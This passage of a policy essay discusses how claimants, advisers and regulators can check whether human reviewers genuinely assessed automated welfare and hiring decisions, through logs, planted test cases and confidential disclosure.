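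Banning these tools altogether would be a mistake. A reviewer who has read the file and decided may use one to turn his rough notes into plain English, and Ruth would benefit. The important thing is whether he formed a view before the software wrote one for him. An office could ask him to enter a provisional decision and one reason before the drafting tool becomes available. It could also keep his original entry, mark and date later changes, and tell claimants when software drafted the text. Laux's list in the EDPS paper also includes whether human oversight itself relies on AI.

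None of this proves that the reviewer thought about the case, because he could type "agree" sixty times. Evidence from outside the note is therefore more valuable. If an officer writes that he read the payslip, but the log shows that nobody opened it, the note is false however well it reads. Test cases with planted mistakes also help, because a reviewer who relies on generated reasons will tend to approve the mistakes. An appeal body can also question the reviewer in person, but only in a few cases.

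### Who should receive which facts

Many of these objections are weaker if different people receive different facts. In one of the Australian responses that Lyons and colleagues analysed, Microsoft recommended fitting explanations to each recipient's needs. The suggestion is sensible, although companies have an interest in keeping the public version short.

As with trade secrets, a regulator or court can examine cut-off scores, individual reviewers' records and other claimants' files without publishing them. Lawyers, unions and advice centres could receive more information than a single claimant does, under a duty of confidentiality, and compare many cases. An adviser who sees that the office refused fifty clients with late holiday pay can recognise a pattern that no client could see from their own case.

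Regulators can also discover things that applicants cannot. In 2026, the ICO examined British employers' use of automated recruitment tools. Many employers said the tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested that often no person was meaningfully involved, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, a law firm's account. A rejected applicant would have had only the employer's description of how the decision was made.

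But confidential disclosure protects people only if the regulator or court examines what is disclosed. Regulators have limited staff, courts are expensive, and both can take years to decide. Several responses in *Conceptualising Contestability* also warned against relying on affected people to start every challenge. A regulator could instead inspect random samples of reviews each year and publish the results without names.

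Sending its records to a regulator should not be enough to fulfil an office's duty. Ruth has to decide within a month whether to appeal, and an inspection next year will come too late to help her. The office would need an unusually strong reason to refuse to tell her whether somebody opened her file, what they read, why they agreed and whether they could have changed the result. These facts are about her own claim, reveal no other claimant's data and need not identify the reviewer.
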